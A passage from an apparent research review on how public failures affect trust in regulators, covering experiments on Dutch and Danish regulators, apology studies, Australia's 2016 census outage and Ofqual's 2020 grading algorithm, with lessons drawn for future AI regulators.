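| Benevolence | -0.14 | -0.02 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Integrity | -0.13 | +0.09 | -0.04 | +0.14 |
| Average of the three | -0.10 | -0.08 | -0.10 | 0.00 |

The articles lowered perceived competence by more than chance could easily explain, while no text reliably affected perceived benevolence or integrity. People took the error as a sign of poor ability without concluding that the AFM was dishonest or did not care about them. This is good evidence for premise 1, because it comes from a regulator's real mistake and real news coverage. But the effect was modest, a fall of 0.28 points, or 7% of the rating scale's range.

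People who found the news on their own reacted in much the same way. Within the control group, ratings of competence fell by 0.36 among those who had seen the news and by 0.07 among those who had not. The gap of 0.29 is close to the effect of the articles. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who follow news about a financial regulator may differ from those who don't. Still, it counts against the usual objection that people in survey experiments react only because a researcher has shown them a text.

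The error may have done more harm than the table suggests. More than half of the participants had seen the news before the second survey, so the article repeated what they already knew. The AFM had also admitted to weak supervision half a year earlier, which may partly explain its low average competence rating before the press release (about 2.6, below the midpoint of 3).

The participants were an unusual group, drawn from a panel that the AFM uses for its consumer research. The panel's members were 81% men and had an average age of 61. About half invested in the stock market, compared with fewer than one in five Dutch people. One of the three authors worked for the AFM. The second survey came only two days after the press release, so nobody knows whether the ratings had recovered a month later.

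The AFM's error was technical, and it hurt small firms more than the general public. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues thought that a health inspectorate would suffer more than the AFM did if patients died because it had supervised a hospital badly. An AI regulator that mishandled a review of developers' paperwork would be in much the same position as the AFM, but a regulator that cleared a model which then shut down a hospital's computers would not.

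All the questions were about trust. Nobody asked participants whether firms and citizens should still accept the AFM's decisions, which leaves premise 2 untested.

### Whether it helps to break the news first

Crisis communication researchers say that an organisation "steals thunder" when it reports its own failure before journalists do. Earlier experiments, mostly in artificial settings, found that organisations gain credibility this way. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues treat the AFM's press release as an example of stealing thunder, and conclude that an agency can announce bad news without necessarily losing trust.

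Their experiment, however, cannot show what the AFM gained by speaking first, because no group heard about the error from a journalist who had uncovered it. The AFM had announced the error itself in every case, and even the newspaper articles that some participants read drew partly on its press release. The experiment compares an apologetic account of the error, which focused on future improvements, with a critical account, which focused on what had gone wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they also cannot separate the effect of early disclosure from the effect of the apology and the plans for improvement.

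The bottom row of the table is another reason for doubt. Averaged over the three qualities, people who read the press release lost as much trust as people who read *De Telegraaf*, because they marked the AFM down slightly on benevolence and integrity. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But if people had given the AFM credit for admitting its failure, its integrity rating should have risen, and it did not. In Eiser and White's questionnaires, by contrast, managers of a nuclear plant gained trust by being open about a false alarm. Perhaps people reward openness more readily when the mistake was being too cautious than when it was poor supervision.

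Few people read press releases. Even in this panel, only 15% said they had seen the AFM's, while 28% had read about the affair on Nu.nl. An agency that publishes its own error should expect most people to learn about it from critical coverage and to think the agency less competent because of it. The stronger argument for disclosure is that a cover-up would turn a competence failure into an integrity failure, but this experiment did not test that argument.

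### Five replies to an accusation

Regulators often cannot choose when an error becomes public, because a journalist finds it first and asks for a comment. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (*Damage control*, 2025) tested what a regulator should say at that point. Between April and June 2022, they gave a representative sample of 1,568 Danish adults invented but realistic news stories about three real regulators, which oversee food, data protection and finance. Each person read two stories.

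In the food story, people fell ill from broccoli with too much pesticide on it. In the data protection story, hackers took personal data from a hospital's unsecured server. In the finance story, a bank charged its customers too much because of a fault in its computer system. All three stories accused the regulator of under-regulation. A second finance story accused the regulator of over-regulation.

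Some participants read a version in which nobody had asked the regulator for a comment. In the other versions, the regulator replied in one of five ways:

- silence: it declined to make a statement
- an excuse: it admitted that there was a problem but said that it had lacked resources
- a justification: it admitted that there was a problem but said that it had worked within acceptable standards
- an apology: it accepted responsibility and apologised unconditionally to the people affected
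- a promise of action: it accepted responsibility and said that it had assigned more staff to prevent a repeat

Participants then rated the regulator's competence, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into one score for trust. The table combines the excuse with the justification, and the apology with the promise:

| Average trust | No comment requested | Silence | Admitted the problem | Accepted responsibility |
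|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, under-regulation | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection, under-regulation | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance, under-regulation | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Finance, over-regulation | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 |

In all three stories about under-regulation, trust was about half a point lower when the regulator stayed silent than when it accepted responsibility. Compared with a story in which nobody had asked for a comment, silence lowered trust by 0.36 points for food, 0.30 for finance and 0.08 for data protection, but none of these gaps was statistically reliable. Aleksovska and colleagues conclude that silence is the least effective strategy, but their data support only the weaker claim that a regulator misses a chance to raise trust by refusing to comment, and may not lower it.

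The researchers had expected accepting responsibility to work best, because it settles who is to blame, but it showed no statistically significant advantage over admitting the problem. When they looked at the replies individually, only the justification and the promise of action did better than silence. The justification did better for food and finance, and the promise for data protection and finance. The apology and the excuse did not do better than silence in any field. An AI regulator that is short of engineers may be right to blame parliament for the shortage, but the Danish results suggest that this excuse will win it little trust.

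In food and data protection, the choice of reply affected only ratings of benevolence and integrity. In finance, it also affected perceived competence. A well-chosen reply can therefore persuade people that the regulator is honest and cares about them, even if they still think it is bad at its job.

A justification may also work better for some regulators than for others. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues told 1,546 Dutch adults about a regulator's decision either to punish an organisation that had broken the rules or to give it more time. Some also read how the regulator had reached the decision, or why. Information about the decision raised trust in the education and health inspectorates but not in the AFM, the financial regulator, and giving the reasons had an extra effect only for the education inspectorate.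 The experiment involved no error by the regulator, so it is only indirect evidence about replies to an accusation. People may find it easier to judge a regulator's reasons in a field they know, and most have some experience of schools and hospitals. If so, an AI regulator's explanations of how it tests models would be closer to the AFM's case.

After the accusation of over-regulation, no reply reliably changed overall trust. An AI regulator that had wrongly blocked a harmless model might gain little public trust by apologising, though the developer might appreciate it. But the researchers tested over-regulation only in finance, where people may see it as an inconvenience for banks.

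### How much trust the accusations cost

The researchers had expected people to react more strongly to under-regulation, which can endanger them directly, than to over-regulation. But when nobody had asked the regulator for a comment, trust was almost the same after both accusations, at 3.38 and 3.41. This result doesn't show whether either accusation lowered trust, because everyone in the experiment read about a failure and nobody rated the regulators beforehand.

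Danes who read a story accusing the financial regulator of under-regulation gave it an average rating of 3.38, and those who read one accusing it of over-regulation gave it 3.41. The experiment did not measure how Danes who had read neither story would rate the regulator, so it can't show how much either accusation lowered its rating. If they would have given it 4.4, the losses were 1.02 and 0.99 points. If they would have given it 3.5, the losses were only 0.12 and 0.09. Since the researchers assigned the stories at random, the two groups should have started from the same level, so the two losses were about equal whatever their size. With only about 125 people in each group, though, the true losses could differ by up to a third of a point in either direction.

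Aleksovska and colleagues asked participants about trust only once, because asking twice might have led them to stick to their first answer or guess the experiment's purpose. A separate group that read no story about a failure would have avoided this problem and shown how much the failure reduced trust.

*Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough comparison with the 2022 results. It reports an experiment from June and July 2021 with 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. The experiment used a similar measure of trust and two similar incidents, vegetables with too much pesticide and hackers who stole data from a hospital. But in these stories the regulator was dealing with the offender and nobody accused it of anything. The researchers estimated that Danes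 who read that the regulator had applied the rules flexibly and given only a warning would rate it at about 4.7 for food, 4.6 for data protection and 4.4 for finance. In 2022, after an accusation of under-regulation and no comment from the regulator, the Danish scores were lower by 0.7, 1.3 and 1.0 points, respectively.

Losses of that size would be much larger than the AFM's, even allowing for the longer scale. They probably overstate the harm an accusation does, because the two experiments used different samples and different finance stories, and in 2022 people had actually fallen ill from the vegetables. The comparison still suggests that accusations of lax regulation did the Danish regulators some harm.

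The six-country experiment mainly tested whether people trust a tough regulator more. This matters after an error because an agency that has just looked weak may be tempted to impose a large fine. Participants read that the regulator had applied the rules strictly or flexibly, had imposed a high fine or given a warning, and had or had not let the offender explain itself. A control group read only about the offence.

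On average across the countries and fields, reading about enforcement made no reliable difference to trust. Strictness raised trust by 0.13 points on the seven-point scale compared with flexibility, and a high fine raised it by 0.14 compared with a warning. Hearing the offender's side had no consistent effect. In Denmark, the difference between staying silent and accepting responsibility was more than three times the effect of a high fine.

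Toughness might help more after an error. The strongest effects were in Israel, where trust in regulators was lowest, and Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that trust elsewhere may have been near the highest level a regulator can expect. If so, an agency that had just lost trust could gain more. But none of the regulators in this experiment had made a mistake, so nobody has tested the idea. People might also see a sudden large fine as an attempt to distract them from the error.

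### Apologies for incompetence and for dishonesty

The weak effect of apologies in Denmark is surprising, because crisis communication researchers have generally considered an apology the best way to restore a company's image. The linguist Fuoli contrasts this advice with experiments on trust between individuals, in which an apology sometimes reduces trust more than a denial does, depending on what the person is apologising for.

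In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant and asked them to act as the hiring manager. In the film, the recruiter has heard from the accountant's references that she filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. In one version she did not know the tax rules well enough, and in another she filed it incorrectly on purpose. She either admits the error, apologises and says it will not happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

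The students were generally more willing to hire her and give her responsible work if she had apologised after being accused of ignorance. When the accusation was deliberate misconduct, they were more willing if she had denied it. The researchers reason that an apology confirms the fault but also signals that the person will do better. One failure is weaker evidence about ability than one dishonest act is about character, so the promise of improvement outweighs an admission of ignorance but not one of misconduct.

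In a follow-up with 102 business students, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, added a version in which the accountant says that the matter is confidential and neither confirms nor denies the accusation. These were the average ratings, where higher is better:

| Accusation and reply | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 4.55 | 4.98 | 4.47 |
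| Ignorance, denial | 4.44 | 4.21 | 3.94 |
| Ignorance, no comment | 4.28 | 4.17 | 3.89 |
| Misconduct, apology | 5.51 | 2.22 | 3.06 |
| Misconduct, denial | 5.73 | 4.41 | 4.29 |
| Misconduct, no comment | 5.35 | 3.57 | 3.29 |

Refusing to comment was about as bad for the accountant's chances of getting the job as the worse of the other two replies, whichever accusation the accountant faced. Ferrin and colleagues had predicted this because a refusal neither denies the fault nor offers any prospect of improvement.

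Apologising for ignorance, rather than denying the error, barely raised the accountant's competence rating, from 4.44 to 4.55, but raised her integrity rating from 4.21 to 4.98. In the earlier experiment, too, Kim and colleagues found that her perceived integrity explained how her reply affected the decision to hire her. This fits the Danish results for food and data protection, where the regulator's reply changed how honest and well-meaning it seemed but not how competent. If premise 1 is right, and an error harms a regulator mainly by lowering its perceived competence, an apology does not repair that harm, though it may win back some trust by making the regulator seem more honest and well-meaning.

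An accusation can do damage before anyone has proved it. Ferrin and colleagues asked another 36 students to rate the accountant just before and after the recruiter raised the accusation, with no reply from the accountant. The accusation of ignorance lowered her competence rating from 5.21 to 3.35, though it was only hearsay. The researchers connect this with experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and reject it only if they then have the time and motivation to question it. The students knew the accountant only from a short film, so a drop this large may not be typical.

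Facts that come out later can change which reply was best. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues told participants whether the accused person had been at fault. Trust recovered better if a guilty person had apologised and an innocent one had denied the accusation. This matters for regulators because inquiries, court cases and leaked emails often eventually reveal what an agency did. In the Danish experiment, where a justification worked well, participants could not check whether the regulator had worked within acceptable standards. If an inquiry later found that it had not, the justification would probably do more harm than an apology.

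An agency that has published false references in a report would do better to admit the error and say how it will check its documents in future, since a denial would be useless. If someone falsely accuses it of softening the report to please a developer, these experiments suggest that it should deny this clearly and at once rather than decline to comment while it investigates. It is uncertain how well the experiments apply to agencies. The accountant was one person whom the students might have to work with, and people may not think that a public body has a character in the same sense.

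### Whether officials and firms reward improvement

Of the replies tested in Denmark, a promise to assign more staff was among the most effective, but participants rated the regulator immediately, before it could keep or break the promise. Officials and regulated firms are better placed to see what the regulator does next. In 2020, for *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues asked 752 people in six EU countries to judge an invented energy regulator. The participants worked in food safety, data protection or finance, and included politicians, civil servants, company managers and interest-group staff.

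Participants read that an independent committee had criticised the regulator for struggling to recruit highly qualified staff, for irregularities in its purchasing, and for applying its rules too strictly, without regard to differences between companies. A follow-up review by the committee a few years later found either that the regulator had improved or that it had not. On an eleven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the improved regulator at 6.32 and in the other at 5.18. The gap is 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a few sentences of text.

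Improvement raised trust in the regulator by about the same amount among firms and business associations as among everyone else, although the researchers had expected firms to react more strongly than public officials because firms bear the costs of bad regulation. Firms and business associations trusted the regulator less overall, at 5.43 compared with 5.94 for everyone else. AI developers, who deal with their regulator directly, might therefore trust it more for hiring better engineers even if they dislike its rules.

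Every version of the story began with criticism, so the experiment compares correcting faults with leaving them uncorrected. It cannot show how much the criticism reduced trust, or whether the improved regulator fully regained it. The committee criticized both weak skills and irregular purchasing, and some participants may have taken the purchasing as a sign of dishonesty. Participants also judged an invented agency outside their own field from a short text, whereas a developer forms its opinion of a real regulator over years of meetings.

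Half the participants read that the regulator was an EU body, and half that it was a national one. The average scores, 5.68 and 5.84, were too close to tell apart. Developers and officials may therefore hold the Commission's AI Office and a national authority to the same standard. However, the text mentioned the level of government only at the beginning, so some participants may have forgotten it before they gave their rating.

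## Trust in real agencies before and after a public failure

The experiments on finance, food and other regulators measured opinion within minutes or days of the bad news. Regulators operate for years after an error, so it also matters how long any loss of trust lasts. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) and Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, each had a public failure in the middle of a long series of surveys. The ABS shut down its online census form on census night in August 2016. Ofqual's grading algorithm caused so much anger in August 2020 that the government abandoned it within days.

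### What a convincing case needs

To attribute a fall in trust to an error, researchers need a measure of trust from before the error. Without one, they cannot tell a regulator that lost trust from one that never had much. They also have to ask the same question in the same way afterwards, because changing the wording or switching from telephone to web can shift the answers by several points. They need a comparison body that made no mistake, since trust in different public bodies often rises and falls together. The agency also should not have had another crisis between the two surveys.

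With a comparison body, the calculation is simple:

effect of the error = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Suppose surveys taken before and after a blunder by an AI regulator show trust in it falling from 60% to 52%, while trust in an aviation regulator that did nothing wrong falls from 70% to 65%. Subtracting the aviation regulator's five-point fall from the AI regulator's eight-point fall leaves three points attributable to the blunder. This assumes that trust in the AI regulator would also have fallen by five points without the blunder. Researchers can check that assumption only if they have several earlier surveys that show whether trust in the two agencies moved together.

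Small falls in trust are also hard to detect. With trust at around 60%, pollsters need about 1,500 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of five percentage points, and about 4,200 for a fall of three. These figures include only people who have an opinion. If only one adult in four knows enough about an AI regulator to rate it, pollsters need 6,000 interviews to get 1,500 usable answers. They need fewer if they question the same people both times, as the study of the Dutch financial regulator did.

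### Census night in Australia

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) is a statistics agency, not a regulator, although people who refuse to complete its census can be prosecuted. Its closest counterpart in AI governance is probably the UK AI Security Institute, which also publishes measurements and has little influence if people doubt them.

*Coming back from #censusfail* (Kalisch and Padula, 2022) is partly a participant's account, because David Kalisch ran the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) during the 2016 census. The ABS had urged most households to fill in the census online. On census night, 9 August, attackers flooded the website with traffic. The system withstood three attacks, but at about 7.30 pm, after a suspected fourth, people could no longer reach the form. The alternative router was not available, and a monitoring system run by the contractor, IBM, suggested that someone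 was copying census data out. The ABS took the form down at 7.45 pm, just as it expected demand to peak.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) had no communications plan for a breakdown and needed a minister's approval for any statement, so it did not tell the public until 8.50 pm. Millions of calls to the census hotline went unanswered. At about 2.30 am, staff found that the monitoring system had raised a false alarm and that no data had been lost. The online form was restored on 11 August, after almost 43 hours. By then newspapers had run headlines like "Worst Census ever", and the prime minister had blamed the ABS and IBM on the radio and said heads would roll.

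A Senate committee later called the decision to close the form "entirely correct". The competence failure was in the preparation. According to Kalisch and Padula, the ABS trusted IBM too much because the company had delivered the online census in 2006 and 2011, and the agency did not get enough independent checks of IBM's work. The ABS had also bought the system in a rush after years of budget cuts. An AI regulator that depends on a contractor to run its tests could fail in the same way.

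The ABS was already in a dispute over data retention when the outage happened. It had announced that it would keep names and addresses for four years instead of the previous period of about 18 to 24 months, and several members of parliament said they would withhold their names or boycott the census. Some people may therefore have lost trust in the ABS that August because of its data policy, regardless of the outage.

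### Four surveys in fifteen years

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) has hired outside firms four times to ask Australians how much they trust it and its statistics. The figures come from the bureau's *In ABS we trust* (2010), *Trust in ABS and ABS Statistics* (2015 and 2020) and *Report on measuring trust in the ABS and our statistics* (2025). They combine people who "tend to trust" the ABS with those who trust it greatly.

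| Survey | Method | People | Trust the ABS | Trust its statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2010 | Household quota sample | 2,379 | 92% | |
| June–July 2015 | Telephone | 2,200 | 81% | 76% |
| March–May 2020 | Telephone | 2,203 | 87% | 85% |
| May 2025 | Mostly online | 2,267 | 90% | 89% |

Trust rose six points between 2015, a year before the outage, and 2020, less than four years after it. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than three points, so the rise was probably not due to sampling error.

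The ABS also surveyed expert users of its statistics, mostly academics. All respondents in 2015 and 2020 said they trusted it, as did 99% in 2025. But the ABS drew up the survey list itself, largely from people who were in contact with it and had agreed to take part. Academics who had given up on its data were unlikely to be included.

The only fall in the general series, from 92% to 81%, came before the outage. Kalisch and Padula mention major errors in the employment figures for August 2014, less than a year before the 2015 survey. These errors could have contributed to the fall. A change in method could also explain much of it. The 2010 survey drew its sample from a directory of landline numbers, while half of the 2015 interviews were on mobile phones. In its notes on the 2015 survey, the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) says it adjusted the 2010 results to allow for this. The adjustment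 depends on an untestable assumption, so the ABS tells readers to treat the comparison as indicative only.

How the outage appears to have affected trust depends on which earlier survey is used as the baseline. Trust in 2020 was six points higher than in 2015 but five points lower than in 2010. The 2015 survey is the better baseline because it used the same method as the 2020 survey and was conducted closer to the outage. But if the employment errors had already lowered trust by 2015, part of the later rise may have been a recovery from them.

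### A fall that the surveys could have missed

Nobody asked the trust question between July 2015 and March 2020, so trust could have fallen sharply and recovered between surveys. If the outage lowered trust in the ABS by 12 points and the loss then halved every year, about one point would have remained by March 2020, a little over three and a half years later. These surveys could not detect a loss that small. If the loss halved only every three years, about five points would have remained. The surveys are therefore much better evidence against a large, lasting loss than against a large, brief one.

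People who distrust a statistics agency may refuse to answer its surveys. In 2015, only 18.5% of the people the pollsters tried to reach gave an interview. If, hypothetically, 72% of Australians trusted the ABS, and 20% of them agreed to an interview but only 12% of other Australians did, the survey would measure trust at 81%, as it did in 2015. If the outage then lowered the second group's response rate to 8%, measured trust would rise to 87% even though nobody had changed their mind.

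There is no sign that people who distrusted the agency refused the survey, but the danger is greater for a statistics agency than for most bodies, because people who distrust data collectors can act on that distrust by refusing a survey. An AI regulator could reduce the problem by having a university or polling firm ask about several agencies at once, without saying which agency is paying.

### The pandemic as a rival explanation

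The 2020 survey took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Australians' trust in nearly all their institutions was rising. For *Data trust and data privacy in the COVID-19 period*, Biddle, Edwards and colleagues used surveys of an Australian National University panel from October 2018 and May 2020. Panel members rated from 1 to 10 how far they trusted eight types of organisation to keep their data private, and about 1,800 people answered both times. Trust in all eight types rose, and the main factor was growing confidence in government generally. The share of Australians confident in the federal government rose from 27% in January 2020 to 57% in April.

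The average score for the ABS, one of the eight, rose from 6.42 to 7.10, according to iTnews' *ANU finds health crisis improves trust in govt, business to handle data*. That is a rise of 11%, while scores for banks, telephone companies and online shops rose by almost 30%, though from lower levels. The comparison is useful because Biddle and colleagues used the same wording for every organisation, and because the worry on census night was about private data. They warn that the two surveys led up to the question differently, with the 2020 survey asking it after a set of questions about gambling. The first survey was also taken two years after the outage, so it cannot show how much the outage reduced trust.

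A separate opinion poll tells a similar story about other institutions. These figures from Essential Report's *Trust in Institutions* (2020) start a month after census night and give the share of people with "some" or "a lot of" trust:

| Institution | September 2016 | March 2019 | April 2020 | Change since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Parliament | 26% | 35% | 53% | +27 |
| Local council | 36% | 43% | 53% | +17 |
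| Reserve Bank | 47% | 49% | 60% | +13 |
| Federal police | 63% | 66% | 68% | +5 |
| High Court | 57% | 58% | 61% | +4 |

These institutions could serve as comparisons, but the result depends on which one is used. Trust in the ABS rose by six points between 2015 and 2020. That was seven points less than expected when compared with the Reserve Bank, another expert economic body, but two points more than expected when compared with the High Court. The police and the court may be fairer comparisons, since trust in them was already fairly high and had less room to grow. However, neither calculation is conclusive, because Essential worded its question differently and the figures in the table start after the outage.

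The 2025 survey partly answers the objection about the pandemic, because trust in the ABS was still 90% long after the emergency ended. SBS's *How do Australians really feel about each other?* reports that Australians' trust in one another, by contrast, was lower in 2025 than five years earlier. But the ABS had moved its survey from the telephone to an online panel, whose members had already agreed to answer surveys regularly and may think better of statisticians than most people do. That change could easily explain the three-point gain since 2020, but it could less easily hide a loss of ten or more points that had lasted since 2016.

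### Whether people still filled in the form

Legitimacy is about accepting a body's decisions, so what people did after the outage may be better evidence of it than what they said. Four days after census night, responses were back at the level the ABS had planned for, and they soon exceeded it. The final household response rate was 95.1%, compared with 96.5% in 2011. An independent panel found the data about as good as in earlier censuses, although critics had told the Senate inquiry that trust, and with it the quality of the data, would plummet. Only 1.2% of the forms counted by the time of the inquiry had no name on them, according to Parliament of Australia's *Census 2016*, even though names were what the privacy campaigners objected to most.

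The census is compulsory, however, and people had heard that they could be fined $180 a day. Some elderly people without a paper form were terrified when the website failed. Completing the census is therefore weak evidence of trust. A survey that the ABS commissioned is better evidence of legitimacy. It found that over 80% of Australians agreed that the census should be compulsory, and about 97% intended to complete it. The inquiry did not compare these figures with any from before the outage, so they show that support for the ABS's authority was high afterwards but not whether it had fallen.

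Cooperation did not decline at the next census either. The share of people whom the census missed fell from 3.7% in 2016 to 2.8% in 2021, according to the bureau's *Conclusions and observations*. This fits the Dutch experiment, in which an error lowered ratings of competence but left ratings of honesty and goodwill almost unchanged. People may be willing to give their details to an office they think is honest even if they doubt its ability to run a website.

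Public trust in the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) may have recovered before the agency had fixed the problem. The Australian National Audit Office examined the plans for the 2021 census and judged them only "partly effective". It found that the ABS had not acted on all the lessons of 2016, particularly on cyber security. Most citizens never read audit reports, so their trust can recover because nothing has gone wrong lately, even while the weakness that caused the first failure remains.

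### England's grading algorithm

When the pandemic closed schools in England in 2020, the government cancelled that summer's GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which decide university places. Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise teachers' estimated grades. Walker (2020) reported in the *New Statesman* that the algorithm lowered the results of 40% of A-level students. After days of protest, the government gave students the higher of the teachers' estimate and the algorithm's grade.

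On 17 August 2020 the polling firm YouGov asked 2,384 adults in Great Britain how the government had handled the exam results, and 75% answered "badly". This poll cannot show how trust in the regulator changed, because it was a single poll taken after the event and it asked about the government.

YouGov runs a series of surveys for Ofqual among teachers, head teachers, students, parents, employers, universities and the general public. In the mid-2010s these surveys covered Ofqual itself. *Perceptions of A Levels, GCSEs and Other Qualifications in England* (2014) has a section on what people knew about the regulator and thought of it, and *Some thoughts on perceptions* (2015), a post on Ofqual's blog, lists the same topic among the aims of the next survey. The report on the late 2020 survey covers trust in exams, the accuracy of marking, appeals and cheating, but has no section on Ofqual.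 The case therefore cannot be used to test trust in a regulator, though it can still show what happened to trust in the exams that Ofqual regulates.

The survey asked people whether they agreed that GCSEs and A levels were trusted qualifications, first in general and then in the year of the survey. The earliest column below comes from Education Business' *Ofqual releases latest perceptions of qualifications*, and the others from Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) and *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2023).

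| Agree that they are trusted | Last survey before the algorithm | November–December 2020 | November–December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSEs in general | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| A levels in general | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| That year's GCSEs | Not asked | 27% | 51% |
| That year's A levels | Not asked | 29% | 52% |

The 27% and 75% figures come from the same people in the same survey, although Booth's *Trust in GCSEs plummets after exams fiasco, Ofqual survey reveals* presented the difference between them as a fall. Trust in GCSEs in general had not fallen since the previous survey, and more people thought GCSE marking was accurate (46%, up from 39%).

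Ofqual's report concludes the opposite, that the arrangements for 2020 were not associated with any fall in general confidence. The questionnaire made this result likely, because YouGov reminded people of the unusual arrangements and then told them to answer the first set of questions about exams in general rather than any one year. Someone who had lost much of their confidence in exams might still have agreed that GCSEs are trusted in a normal year. The steady figures show that most people treated 2020 as an exception when YouGov asked them to, but they may not have done so on their own.

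Students sat exams again in 2022, with some extra support, but trust in that year's GCSEs was still 23 points lower than trust in GCSEs in general. The gap in 2020 was 48 points, so roughly half of it also appeared in a year without the algorithm, either because people were still uneasy about the pandemic's effect on schools or because they rate any particular year more harshly than exams in general. The remaining 25 points or so include the effect of the algorithm, but also the effects of cancelling exams and relying on teachers' estimates, which many people might have distrusted even if Ofqual had made no mistake.

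These results appear to fit David Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support, since people condemned one year's grades but kept their faith in the system. However, the German panel study, whose participants were not told to keep the two apart, found that specific and diffuse attitudes tended to move together.

In *Can Ofqual Recover?*, Yallop (2021), a trustee of an association for home-educated students, argued that within eighteen months Ofqual had lost control of exam standards, given up its independence and "demolished public confidence". The survey contradicts the last claim if it means confidence in exams. He may have been right about confidence in Ofqual itself, and Ofqual cannot easily refute him because it stopped asking the public about that.

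### What might make a loss last

No one measured a fall in trust in an agency from start to finish in either case. The cases therefore cannot show what makes a loss of trust last, but they offer some hints about personal harm, repetition and party politics.

Personal harm is the best-supported explanation. Among young people, who had just received the grades or knew people who had, agreement that A levels are trusted qualifications fell from 86% to 80% between the last survey before the algorithm and the end of 2020, although the overall figure did not move. The share of young people who thought on-screen exams would be fairer than pen and paper also fell, from 48% to 34%, though months of online lessons may have had as much to do with that as the algorithm. The census outage, by contrast, frustrated most households for an evening, and they had until late September to send in their answers.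 An AI regulator should probably expect people harmed by its mistake to remember it longer than those who only read about it, and a national average can hide their loss of trust.

Exams in England were disrupted again in 2021, and students again received grades from their teachers. In Ofqual's public sentiment survey, people were much less likely to think that year's grades were free from bias than grades from before the pandemic. Trust in a single year's exams had not returned to the general level by the end of 2022. Because the second disruption followed so soon, nobody can tell how quickly trust would have recovered from the first.

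The ABS was luckier. In 2017 the government told it to survey every registered voter on same-sex marriage in less than 100 days, and a Sydney newspaper called its staff "Census Bunglers". The bureau completed the survey without another public breakdown. It also had a long record of reliable work. Kalisch and Padula say that it published about 500 statistical releases a year, rarely with errors in more than one of them, and had a serious problem with a key figure only once every four or five years. An observer who knew this record had good reason to treat the outage as an exception. A new AI regulator could not publish 500 decisions a year unless it were very large, so it will take much longer to build such a record.

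The two cases provide little evidence about how concealment affects trust, because it was not the main complaint in either country. The ABS was slow to inform the public on the night, but by the next morning it had said that no data was lost, and Kalisch had apologised in front of the press at Parliament House. On 11 August the privacy commissioner confirmed that nobody had gained improper access to personal information. If the ABS had been hiding a real theft of data, the loss of trust might have been quite different.

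Party politics could lower trust in an agency even if the agency has made no error. Suppose 80% of the governing party's supporters trust the agency and 60% of everyone else does. If the party's support drops from half of the population to 30%, average trust falls from 70% to 66%. In Britain, views of the pandemic response were already divided by party a month before the exam results. King's College London's *Coronavirus fallout* found that 60% of Labour voters thought the government had handled the crisis badly, compared with 21% of Conservative voters.

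The people who told YouGov that the government had handled the exam results badly probably included many besides its usual opponents, because only 42% of the public had said the same about the pandemic as a whole. In Australia the prime minister blamed the ABS, and the opposition blamed the prime minister. No party had much reason to defend the bureau or to stay hostile to it, which may have helped it recover, but this is a guess because the ABS's published results do not divide people by party. Surveys of AI regulators will need to record how people vote, preferably from before the first error, to separate judgments of the regulator from judgments of the government that appointed it.

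## Whether distrust spreads to other bodies

Comparing a regulator that erred with one that did not can mislead if the error also changes trust in the second. In the invented example of an AI regulator and an aviation regulator, suppose that two of the aviation regulator's five lost points came from people who heard about the AI regulator's blunder and began to doubt regulators in general. The blunder then lowered trust in the AI regulator by five points, not three, and in the aviation regulator by two.

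A spillover is a change in trust in one body caused by another body's error. After an error, people might judge each body separately and lose trust only in the one that erred. They might instead transfer their trust to its rivals, or lose trust in all such bodies.

The reasonable reaction depends on what the bodies have in common. With the invented error rates used earlier, one visible error should lower an observer's belief that a regulator is competent from 0.8 to 0.5. Suppose a second regulator has made no visible error but relies on the same contractor for all its testing, so that either both regulators are competent or neither is. The observer's belief that the second is competent should also fall to 0.5. If the two have nothing in common, that belief should stay at 0.8, and if the observer thinks there is an even chance that they share the contractor, it should fall to 0.65. Trust in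 a rival should rise only if the same event reveals something good about it, as when the FDA refused to approve thalidomide and other countries allowed it.

### A health agency, a fringe website and a sports blog

Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, tested these possibilities in three online experiments with 2,951 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. They split the second possibility into two models. In the "informational needs" model, people who lose trust in one source still want information, so they trust every alternative more. In the "social alignment" model, only the source's opponents gain trust. They called the other two possibilities "independent assessment" and "general loss".

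Participants first read short descriptions of a public health agency, an invented news site sceptical of mainstream sources, and an invented sports blog called Hattrick. The agency was the FDA in the first experiment, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the second, and the health department of an unnamed state in the third. Participants then read a story in which one of these sources confidently gave wrong health information and later withdrew it or reversed its position. The first and third experiments used a story about a food compound, and the second used the CDC's real change of advice on face masks early in the pandemic. A control group read about the Academy Awards.

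Everyone then rated each source from 1 to 7 on how far they trusted it, how accurate they thought it was and how likely they were to use it. The table gives the average in the control group, followed by the average among people who had read about the health agency's error:

| Trust in | Experiment 1 (FDA) | Experiment 2 (CDC) | Experiment 3 (state department) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 5.10 → 4.71 | 5.08 → 4.74 | 5.22 → 3.90 |
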